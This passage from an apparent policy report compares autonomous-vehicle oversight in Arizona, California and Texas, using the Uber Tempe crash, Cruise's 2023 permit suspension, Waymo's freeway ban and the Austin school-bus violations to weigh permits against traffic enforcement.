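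When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored the driver's attention in real time, left Volvo's braking system on, dropped the one-second delay and kept to 25 mph. Uber's own simulation indicated that its newer software would have braked more than four seconds before the impact. The settlement, the publicity and the investigation may all have contributed to these changes, and their effects would be hard to separate.

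### The recommendation to Arizona

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing, and the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight" also contributed. It recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for managing the risk of crashes and of inattentive operators, and have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit. Board member Jennifer Homendy called the lack of regulation a "major failing" by both the federal government and Arizona, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

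Some critics questioned the attention to a single death in a year when almost 6,300 pedestrians died on American roads, as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) noted. One crash is weak evidence of how dangerous test cars are on average, but the argument for the recommendation is based on specific decisions the investigators found, which a reviewer could have questioned in advance.

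Arizona did not adopt it. In October 2018 Governor Ducey created an institute to research automated vehicles and advise on policy, but by late 2019 the testing rules had not changed, and another company could still have tested exactly as Uber had. His March 2018 order required a written statement only for cars with nobody inside, and under the 2021 statute a company running a programme like Uber's would still have nothing to file.

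NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* shows a closing date in December 2020 that seems to belong to a parallel recommendation about other states. If so, Arizona's two recommendations would still be open. The Board raised state oversight of testing again in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM*. In a 2025 presentation, Arizona DOT listed better data collection among its next steps and asked which data would be valuable.

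### Would California's permit have caught the fault?

A permit requirement like California's probably would not have prevented the Arizona crash. According to the NTSB, all of Uber's Volvos of the model involved were running the same driving system at the time, and San Francisco was one of the company's five test sites. Cars with the same blind spot for jaywalkers and the same one-second delay were therefore on California roads under a valid permit.

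The rules that Autoblog reprinted suggest why. These were the rules in force when Uber applied:

| What went wrong in Tempe | What California asked of applicants |
|---|---|
| Software made no allowance for jaywalkers | Test in controlled conditions first, then decide whether the car is safe on the road |
| Emergency braking delayed, Volvo's system switched off | Nothing specific |
| One person in the car | One test driver |
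| Driver watching a phone | Driver must actively monitor the car; company supplies an outline of its training |
| Nobody checking the cabin video | Nothing specific |
| No safety plan or safety manager | Nothing specific |

The first requirement came closest to catching the flaw. It required companies to simulate real road conditions as closely as practicable, and a company that tested in good faith for a pedestrian crossing mid-block might have found the problem. But each company decided for itself whether the results were good enough, so California's licence relied on self-certification for the safety of the software. The DMV had ten days to say whether an application was complete, and it had to issue the permit if it was.

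California was stricter about test drivers. An applicant had to show that it could pay $5 million in damages and certify that each test driver had a fairly clean record. The Tempe driver had two recent speeding violations, which might have disqualified her, though the rule counted only certain kinds of violation. Replacing her might have changed little, since Uber had caught many of her colleagues with phones.

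California also required an annual report of each time a human had to take over from the software. This might have exposed how immature Uber's system was, but after a year of testing, Uber's first report was not yet due. The figures can also mislead, because a company can improve them by letting the software keep driving in situations where a cautious company would have a human take over. California filed its revised rules in February, but they took effect two weeks after the crash, according to the history note in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*.

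Pennsylvania's July 2018 guidance addressed the fault more directly. It asked companies how they would deal with inattentive operators, and above 25 mph it called for either a second person in the car or extra training for a lone operator. State officials told the investigators that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced the guidance. Applying was voluntary, but all six companies testing there applied, and the state asked each of them for more information. Under that guidance, Uber would have had to justify using a single operator at 45 mph.

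Even then, much would have depended on how closely officials reviewed the application. Uber already had a phone ban, a drug-testing policy and cabin cameras, which would have made a good impression. A reviewer would have needed to ask how often supervisors checked the video, and Uber could not document that even for the NTSB.

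## California: permits, and what happened when they were cut back

California forbids driverless cars on public roads until the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a permit, and a company that wants to charge passengers also needs a second agency's approval. The testing permit that Uber accepted in 2017 left the safety of the software to the company. In April 2026 the DMV adopted far more demanding rules. The DMV has cut back permits in two prominent cases. It suspended Cruise's in October 2023 and took Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways in November 2026.

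### Three permits, and another approval for fares

A company starts with a permit to test its cars with a trained employee in the driver's seat. It then needs a driverless testing permit to leave that seat empty. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the public may ride in test cars, but the company can't charge them. Commercial use requires a deployment permit.

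Waymo went through every stage. The California DMV let it test with a safety driver from 2014 and without one from October 2018, then issued its deployment permit in September 2021. The permit covered parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, on roads with speed limits up to 65 mph, including in rain and light fog.

A California deployment permit gives legal force to a company's operational design domain, the roads and conditions in which its cars can drive themselves. The company proposes the domain, as it does in Arizona, but it must certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside it and must get the DMV's approval to add new areas.

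Paid rides also need approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates companies that carry passengers for money. On December 12, 2022, Waymo applied to charge for driverless rides. The commission approved the application eight months later, though it acknowledged in its resolution "continued and emerging challenges" with public safety and data reporting. The DMV later approved a much larger area for Waymo, but CBS News reported that the company still needed the commission's permission to carry passengers in San Diego.

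### What the 2026 rules require

The DMV's new rules won final approval on April 28, 2026. They set minimum test mileages, which the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and the law firm Covington both describe:

| | Cars and other light vehicles | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with a test driver | 50,000 | 500,000 |
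| Miles without a driver | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Total before driverless deployment | 100,000 | 1,000,000, at least 200,000 of them in California |
| Extra miles to widen an existing deployment permit | 25,000 | 250,000 |

These distances can expose a crude system. Uber's cars, which struggled to go 13 miles between interventions in 2018, would have needed thousands of interventions to finish the first 50,000 miles. But the distances are far too short to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. A system with ten times that death rate would still have about a 99% chance of finishing its 100,000 miles without killing anyone.

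The safety case therefore matters more than the mileage. It must show that the company's engineering has kept the system from posing an unreasonable risk, and it must cover functional safety, safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. Functional safety concerns what happens when a part breaks. Safety of the intended function concerns hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate, as when Uber's software did not account for jaywalkers.

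The company must also describe how it manages safety, with examples of incidents it detected and how it responded, which Uber would have struggled to do in 2018.

Covington counts at least 14 areas that a safety case must address. The DMV rejected companies' objection that it was asking for more than the industry's own standard, UL 4600. It may hire outside experts to help review the documents.

California's DMV can now refuse a permit if it isn't convinced by a company's argument that its system is safe. In 2017 the DMV had to issue a testing permit to any company whose application was complete. Under the new deployment rules, a company must have done enough testing to satisfy the DMV that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Covington notes that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", which leaves the DMV a lot of discretion.

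California licenses autonomous vehicles without giving them a state driving test, so it doesn't independently certify their capability. Parts of the application are self-certification. For example, the company certifies that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires someone at the company to sign each plan or report under penalty of perjury.

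After deployment, a company needs approval for seven kinds of change:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a rise of more than 15 mph in top speed
- a new area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on driving in fog
- a new vehicle model
- different days or hours of operation

Software updates are not on the list, so a company can install a safety fix overnight, which Arizona's failed bill SB 1417 would have prevented. But a year after approval, the software on the road may differ a great deal from the version the DMV reviewed.

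### Remote staff, data and the power to restrict

Driverless cars depend on remote staff, and the rules distinguish between remote drivers, who steer and brake the car in real time, and remote assistants, who only give it information or a new goal, for instance by confirming that it may go around a parked lorry. The 2026 rules set licensing qualifications, permit requirements and training standards for remote staff. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which explained an early draft of the rules, proposed that companies name every remote driver and assistant and that the DMV issue each of them a permit.

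The safety case must also state the average and maximum delay between the car and its assistant, and explain what prompts a call for help.

Since July 1, 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Officials can also send a company an electronic message marking out an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Phoenix police could have used that power at the Glendale Avenue crash scene in November if they had had it.

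Companies must report their mileage every quarter, which lets officials calculate crash rates without relying on voluntary figures. They must also report system failures and immobilised vehicles, and give the DMV the full version of any federal report they file on a California crash. If NHTSA withdraws the Standing General Order, which requires those federal reports, California's requirement will continue on the order's June 2025 terms. The DMV can also demand camera footage and sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision.

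The reports on system failures replace California's potentially misleading counts of how often a human took over. According to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, commenters supported the change. The new reports might also miss some mistakes, because the DMV defines a system failure as a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. A car that misreads a row of cones and drives past them without detecting a problem may not have malfunctioned in that sense.

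The rules also gave the DMV explicit powers short of suspension. It can limit the number of cars, their speed, and the areas, hours, types of road and weather in which they operate, or require a person on board. If the DMV finds an "imminent hazard", a restriction takes effect at once. The company has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, and the restriction stays in place in the meantime. To have it lifted, the company must submit data on how it fixed the problem and satisfy the DMV. In Arizona, the state must lift a restriction once the company certifies that it has fixed the problem.

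### The U-turn in San Bruno

For years California could withdraw a driverless car's permit but could not give the car a traffic ticket. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, watched a driverless car make an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no human driver, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. A police sergeant told the station he wished a rule had been in place when testing began.

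The DMV could in theory have suspended the fleet's permit over the illegal U-turn, but that would have been far out of proportion. California therefore had a severe penalty for companies but no minor one, the reverse of Arizona's situation.

Since July 1, 2026, a 2024 law, AB 1777, has allowed officers to issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The notice records the violation, time, place and licence plate. During a traffic stop, the officer leaves it with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can then ask for video and sensor data.

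The notice gives the California DMV more information to use when deciding whether to restrict or suspend the company's permit. It carries no fine and does not send the company to traffic court, although the DMV describes the process as letting police "cite AV companies".

| | Ticket to a human driver | Ticket to a company in Arizona | Notice to a company in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | The driver | Whoever filed the company's statement | The company |
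| Fine | Yes | Yes | None |
| Who handles it | A court | A court | The DMV |
| Effect on permission to drive | Repeated violations can lead to suspension | No licence to suspend | The DMV can restrict or suspend the permit |

The notice makes sense for a rich company because losing access to a city would hurt it far more than a traffic fine. But no set number of notices leads to a restriction. Unlike a human driver, who can count the points on her licence, Waymo can't predict when it will lose its permit, and neither can the public. The DMV also depends on the company to forward notices from traffic stops, although officers send the DMV a copy when they issue one without stopping the car.

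### Cruise and the pedestrian, October 2023

Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors (GM), was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On August 10, 2023, the Public Utilities Commission allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed.

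On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing at Fifth and Market streets, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. Pulling over out of traffic is normally a good way to reach a minimal risk condition, and a rule requiring the car to reach one would not have helped her.

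Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole recording.

Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for the company, concluded in January 2024 that staff had played or tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The staff did not describe the dragging aloud because they had decided to rely on the video to show it. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging.

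On October 24 the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. It said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city, including Phoenix, where the California order did not apply.

The financial penalties came later and were small:

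- **June 2024.** The Public Utilities Commission approved a $112,500 penalty for withholding information.
- **September 2024.** Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its first crash reports under the Standing General Order had left out the dragging.
- **November 2024.** Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

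Together these come to about $2.1 million. Press reports put Cruise's settlement with the injured woman at $8 million to $12 million. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 10, 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved the technology into driver assistance for its own cars. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise had not carried passengers in driverless cars since the suspension.

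The suspension hurt Cruise much more than the fines did, but it is hard to say how much it contributed to the closure. Cruise was already losing a lot of money, and GM might have shut it down anyway. Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*, cites the case as an example of how quickly one safety incident can derail a business.

The case also exposed the main weakness of a permit system, in that the regulator often learns what happened from the company it regulates. For ten days the DMV did not have the full video, and Cruise's driverless cars stayed on the road. The DMV acted within 11 days of getting the video, while the federal penalty for the false report took over a year. Prosecutors punished Cruise under a conduct rule against lying to the government, which applies to everyone and would also have applied in Arizona. The two approaches worked together, since criminal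 law punished the false report and the permit let the state stop the cars while investigators were still establishing what had happened.

### Waymo and the freeways, November 2026

Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. By May 2026 its cars had driven into freeway lanes closed for construction several times, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such entries, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) described the recall as a software update for nearly 4,000 vehicles, intended to improve how they recognise work zones and choose routes. Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported the return to freeways in late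 July.

The fix did not prevent further incidents. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The public learned of the ban on November 17.

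The DMV said Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, Associated Press). The rules define an imminent hazard as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the operation continues while officials investigate.

Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated". It also says its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Both sides could be right, because an average over all kinds of road is a poor measure of how the cars behave around workers standing behind cones on a freeway. Those workers have no protection if a car doesn't recognise the closure. Three Waymos also entered the same closure on the same day, which suggests that a flaw in shared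 software can send car after car into the same place, whereas a human driver's mistake is one person's.

This case is a good test of Shavell's argument about acting before harm occurs. Nobody was hurt, so nobody could sue for an injury. A fine for each entry would have been trivial, and the federal recall had already failed. The permit let the state stop freeway driving while Waymo's cars kept serving surface streets, where the company provides more than half a million rides a week. Suspending the whole permit would have been disproportionate, and in 2023 the DMV's rules did not spell out a lesser option.

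The permit system had also already failed once to prevent a repeat of the problem. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that, according to the DMV, the November incidents occurred despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions that followed entries into work zones on May 18. Waymo's driverless cars were back on California freeways within about ten weeks. Either the DMV accepted evidence that turned out to be too weak, or it did not require such evidence before the cars returned to freeways.

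This time Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operational design domain. The DMV has announced no pass mark or timetable. A useful measure would be the number of closures the cars approached and the share they handled correctly, since a raw count of mistakes could fall because the cars drove less. Waymo can still collect this data because it is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The restriction was in force when *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (Kenney, 2026) described it on November 25, and no report of the DMV lifting it had appeared by early December.

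Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other areas where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Cruise had also extended a pause beyond California in 2023. Arizona therefore benefited from a California safety decision without its own permit system, but only because Waymo chose to apply that decision there. A company that ran cars only in Arizona would have no California permit to lose.

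The restriction also makes riders' trips longer, and some riders may drive themselves instead. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on open freeways, the ban could lead to more crashes overall even as it protects people in work zones. The DMV could reduce these drawbacks by allowing freeway trips on routes with no scheduled closures. But some closures are unplanned, and the I-280 incident involved a moving police operation that would not have been on any schedule.

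### Complaints from both sides

Companies complain mostly about delay. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 but could not charge for them in San Francisco until August 2023. Permits account for only part of that gap, because Waymo also needed time to prepare for San Francisco's streets, which are harder to drive.

Driverless trucks are a clearer case. Until April 2026 California prohibited autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, so companies had no permit to apply for, however good their technology. Many California-based companies tested their heaviest trucks in states such as Texas instead, according to Carrier Atlas. The trade publication CCJ wrote in *California sets rules for driverless trucking* that the state had lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona. When an agency hasn't written rules for a technology, a licensing system in effect bans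 it, while conduct rules leave it legal.

The fees are minor, at $3,275 for a deployment application, and preparation is the larger burden. Covington warns that companies must allow time for permit changes, which require new mileage and safety documents, and that California's crash reports overlap with federal ones. It also suggests that some design requirements, such as a visible indicator that the system is driving, may conflict with federal authority over vehicle equipment.

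The mileage requirement is also harder on small companies. If each car covers 100 miles a day, a company with 50 cars can drive 100,000 miles in 20 days, while a start-up with five cars needs 200 days. This fits Stigler's account of regulation, since the rule is easy for established firms to meet and hard for new ones. That may help explain the industry's warm reaction. Jeff Farrah, head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, said the rules gave companies "a clear, workable path", as reported in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. An executive at Kodiak AI, a driverless truck company, also praised them. But truck companies had been waiting for any route into the state, so they had good reason to welcome even a demanding one.

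The Teamsters union, which represents truck drivers, thinks the truck rules are too lax. In 2023 it backed a bill to keep driverless heavy trucks off California's roads, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Mishra, 2026). The union has since sued the state agencies. Its members' jobs are at stake, so it has a reason to oppose driverless trucks even if they turn out to be safe.

The safety objection to driverless trucks still deserves an answer. The DMV has restricted the trucks to approved routes and mostly kept them off local roads with limits of 25 mph or less. But a company can drive up to 800,000 of its million test miles in other states if it files the reports California requires. Even a truck with ten times the average American death rate per mile would have almost a nine in ten chance of completing the million miles without a death. The safety of the first driverless trucks in California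 will therefore depend mainly on how well the DMV and its outside experts evaluate the safety cases.

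## Texas: from traffic law alone to state authorization

Texas initially had even fewer requirements than Arizona. From September 2017 a company could run driverless cars there without filing anything with the state. Since May 28, 2026, a company that carries passengers or goods without a human driver has needed an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV). During the school year before that date, Waymo's cars kept driving past stopped school buses in Austin despite tickets, a software fix and a federal recall.

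### The 2017 law

The first Texas law on driverless cars, SB 2205, passed the Senate by 31 votes to 0 and the House by 137 to 1, according to LegiScan's *TX SB2205* (2017). It let a car drive itself on public roads, with or without anyone inside, if it met five conditions. The car had to be capable of obeying traffic law, carry a recording device, comply with federal law and safety standards, have a Texas title and registration, and carry the usual insurance. Owners could identify a car to the state as automated, but they didn't have to, and no official checked the conditions in advance.

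When the driving system was on, the law treated the system's owner as the car's operator, even if the owner was elsewhere. The Texas Legislature limited this rule to "assessing compliance with applicable traffic or motor vehicle laws". A robotaxi company would therefore get any traffic tickets, but the provision did not settle who would pay damages after a crash.

The law also barred cities and state agencies from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" on the operation of automated cars. Austin could still enforce rules that apply to every driver, including its ordinance on school buses. But neither the city nor TxDMV could ban driverless cars from particular streets or during particular hours.

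### The school buses in Austin

Texas drivers must stop and remain stopped for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around it, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, after a video of the incident reached the news. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

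The Atlanta case prompted the Austin school district to review footage from the cameras on its buses' stop arms. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo, the district's assistant police chief told FOX 7 Austin. By November 20, the district had found 19 violations by Waymos since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, according to its letter to the company, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, a Waymo drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

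Waymo traced the problem to a software release dated August 20, according to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting behind or beside a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

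The fault appeared only when Waymo combined the two features, neither of which was dangerous alone. A permit based on an earlier version of the software would not have caught it. California's rules would not have caught it in advance either, because they require state approval for some changes but not for software updates.

On October 30, Waymo decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it updated the cars between November 5 and November 17. It wrote to reassure the district on November 5. Five of the 19 violations came after that letter, though some of the cars involved may not yet have had the new software. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

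On November 24, Topka, NHTSA's head of defect investigations, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply with that demand and whether it would file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Eight days later, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,067 driving systems, but the company kept its cars running during school hours. Announcing the recall, Waymo's chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

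### Violations after the fix

On December 1, two weeks after Waymo finished updating its fleet, another Waymo passed an Austin school bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute. The district also lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Testimony to the Oregon Legislature quotes the official who provided the buses as saying, "After that, they had another two or three violations."

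The best-documented violation happened at 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an oncoming Waymo stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

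This was a different fault from the one Waymo had fixed. The software correctly stopped and asked for help, and a person gave the wrong answer. A recall deals with a particular defect, while a traffic law forbids passing the bus whatever the reason, so the law also covers mistakes by remote staff.

Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass stopped school buses. Waymo's cars may well do so less often, but outsiders can't check this without knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo for that figure in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

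The Austin district had counted 23 violations by the time the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, opened its own case on January 23, Education Week (2026) reported. Another violation followed on March 25, according to the radio station Talk1370. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Austin's count, which rose by only four in the nine weeks after November 20, compared with 19 in the first part of the school year. NHTSA may be counting incidents in other cities or ones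 the district never saw, but it has kept the total confidential. The query is not a finding that the fix failed.

### What the tickets and the recall achieved

The school district's tickets cost $300 each, according to the blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, so tickets for all 19 violations would have totaled $5,700. Stopping Waymo's Austin service for more than eight hours a day, as the district demanded, would almost certainly have cost the company far more. The fines therefore gave Waymo little financial reason to stop while it worked on the problem, though bad publicity and the federal investigation gave it other reasons to fix it.

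A company can still learn from tickets where its cars go wrong. Waymo's own monitoring had already found the first known case, which did not lead to a ticket. The district's evidence was more useful to regulators, and it existed only because the buses had cameras.

Parking tickets in Austin followed a similar pattern. Of the 83 tickets Waymo had received there, 64 were for the same habit, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026). The figure illustrates how little a single ticket does to change the behaviour of a fleet, although parking badly is much less serious than passing a school bus, and many delivery firms treat parking fines as a cost of doing business.

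Waymo had updated every car more than three weeks before it filed the report, so the recall did not speed up the software change. The recall did put the company's explanation on record, with dates that investigators could compare with later violations, which allowed NHTSA to establish that most incidents came after the fix. However, the agency took almost a year to open the query, and the cars kept driving past schools in the meantime.

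Waymo told reporters in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. If so, the violations that police and schools detected continued for about six months and then stopped or became much rarer. The lack of citations is weaker evidence of improvement than a lack of violations would be, especially because the period included the summer holiday.

A temporary limit on where or when Waymo's cars operated might have reduced the risk sooner. Waymo adopted such a limit in a different recall, after one of its cars drove into floodwater on a Texas road in April 2026. It had no software remedy ready, so it restricted where and in what weather its cars could operate until it had one, according to NHTSA. The school district had asked for the same kind of temporary limit, but Waymo could refuse, and under the 2017 law no Texas official could impose one.

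### A trucking bill

SB 2807 now gives the state some power to do that, but the school-bus cases did not prompt the law. The legislature passed it in its 2025 session, and it took effect on September 1, three weeks before the first violation that Waymo traced to the fault.

The bill seems to have begun as a measure about trucking companies and independent contractors. That is the only subject of the statement of intent by its sponsor, Senator Hagenbuch, in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). Trucking companies feared that if they fitted safety cameras or coached contract drivers, courts might treat those drivers as employees, and the bill prevented that. Hagenbuch called it "narrow, targeted legislation" and did not mention driverless cars, although they take up most of the final act. Legislators therefore probably added those provisions later.

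Texas had already been considering the subject four years earlier, when Gick and Rutter (2021) wrote the white paper *Connected and Automated Vehicle Licensing and Registration* for a state task force.

### What a company must file

SB 2807 covers commercial use of vehicles that can drive themselves without a human, and exempts personal use. The company applies online to TxDMV and acknowledges a written statement, which TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* sets out in six parts. Each vehicle must:

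1. be capable of obeying Texas traffic law
2. carry a recording device
3. have a driving system that complies with federal law
4. be able to reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails
5. have a Texas title and registration
6. carry the required insurance

Only the fourth condition is new, since the others were already conditions of driving under the 2017 law. The recording device must let investigators retrieve information after a crash or other incident, but Texas, unlike California, does not require the company to send the state its data routinely.

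The company must also certify that it has given the state police a plan explaining how firefighters, police and ambulance crews should deal with the vehicle. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 16 companies that have filed plans, including several that make driverless trucks.

TxDMV must approve any complete application. There is no fee, test or expiry date. The company has 30 days to report any material change in what it filed. Operating without authorization is a misdemeanour, and each day is a separate offence.

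The statement closely resembles Arizona's, which omits only the recording device. Texas calls the result an authorization, but at the entry stage the state only acknowledges the company's own certification. It can refuse a company for incomplete paperwork, but not because it doubts that the cars are safe.

The Texas law applies to vehicles at Level 4 or 5 on the industry's scale of automation, which need no human driver in at least some conditions. Tesla had previously told regulators that most of its cars were at Level 2, which requires constant human supervision. Quartz (2026) reported that Tesla had not explained how its Texas fleet reached Level 4. There may be a good explanation, because a company can run different software in its robotaxis and limit where they drive, but TxDMV can approve Tesla's application without receiving one.

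### The power to suspend or restrict

More significantly, Texas can now take away or limit an authorization, which it could not do under the 2017 law. TxDMV may act only if a vehicle "is not in safe operational condition" and endangers the public, which the act defines as having caused or being likely to cause serious bodily injury. Texas law defines serious bodily injury as an injury that creates a substantial risk of death or causes death, serious permanent disfigurement or the lasting loss of a bodily function.

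Since May 28, 2026, police and the public have been able to send complaints to TxDMV, but the department says it is unlikely to act on one that falls below this threshold. Its handout for police, *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), describes the test as driving that "could result" in serious injury. That is a lower standard than the act's "likely to result", and a company contesting a suspension would surely point out the difference.

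| | Arizona | Texas since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State's role at entry | Receives the statement | Must approve a complete application |
| Ground for acting later | Unsafe mechanical condition that endangers people | Unsafe operational condition that has caused or is likely to cause serious injury |
| What the state can act against | The vehicle's registration or operation | The company's authorization or the vehicle's operation |
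| When a restriction starts | Unclear if the company asks for a hearing | After an internal review, before any hearing |
| How it ends | The company certifies a fix | The company makes a fix and certifies it |

"Operational condition" suits software better than Arizona's "mechanical condition", but Texas's injury threshold is probably harder to meet. The act also refers to the authorization "for the vehicle", so a company could argue that TxDMV has to proceed car by car, as Arizona does.

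The company has several chances to avoid a restriction. TxDMV must first send a notice with its evidence and allow a reasonable period to correct the problem. If the company corrects it and certifies that it has done so, the case ends. Otherwise TxDMV issues a decision, which the company has ten days to challenge, and the department then has ten more days to review it. A restriction could therefore start 20 days after the decision. The company can then ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and if the hearing doesn't take place within 60 days of the final decision, the company automatically gets its authorization back.

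Texas has no equivalent of the immediate restriction that California can impose for an imminent hazard, but TxDMV can suspend an authorization at once if the company fails to update its paperwork.

If the act had been enforceable in November 2025, TxDMV could have cited the student in the road as evidence that serious injury was likely, and Waymo could have replied that 19 violations had caused no collisions. If the department had sent a notice on November 20, Waymo could have certified in good faith that it had updated every car on November 17. After the violation on December 1, TxDMV could have argued that the problem was still not corrected and issued a decision. A limit on school-hours driving might then have begun around the Christmas holidays, before the violations in January and March.

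The act leaves ordinary enforcement with the police, who send tickets to the vehicle's owner or the authorization holder. It also lets the state's Public Safety Commission exempt automated vehicles from particular traffic laws if this poses no risk to public safety. Cities still cannot regulate automated vehicles.

### Who holds an authorization

The public register gave Texas its first official count of driverless vehicles. Mishra reported that it listed 577 vehicles for Waymo and 42 for Tesla at the end of May 2026. Parameter, a news site, reported 317 for Avride, 47 for Nuro and 35 for Amazon's Zoox.

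Once a company has an authorization, it can add and remove vehicles itself. By late November, Tesla had listed 1,107 of its two-seat Cybercabs, 285 of them on a single day (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Riders had spotted 518, so many may not have been in service. Even so, the authorization that covered a few dozen cars in May covered more than a thousand six months later, without further approval.

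TxDMV does not appear to have suspended or restricted any company's authorization as of early December 2026. The most visible limit on driverless cars in Texas that autumn was Waymo's own pause on freeway rides after California's ban.

### Nevada's caps

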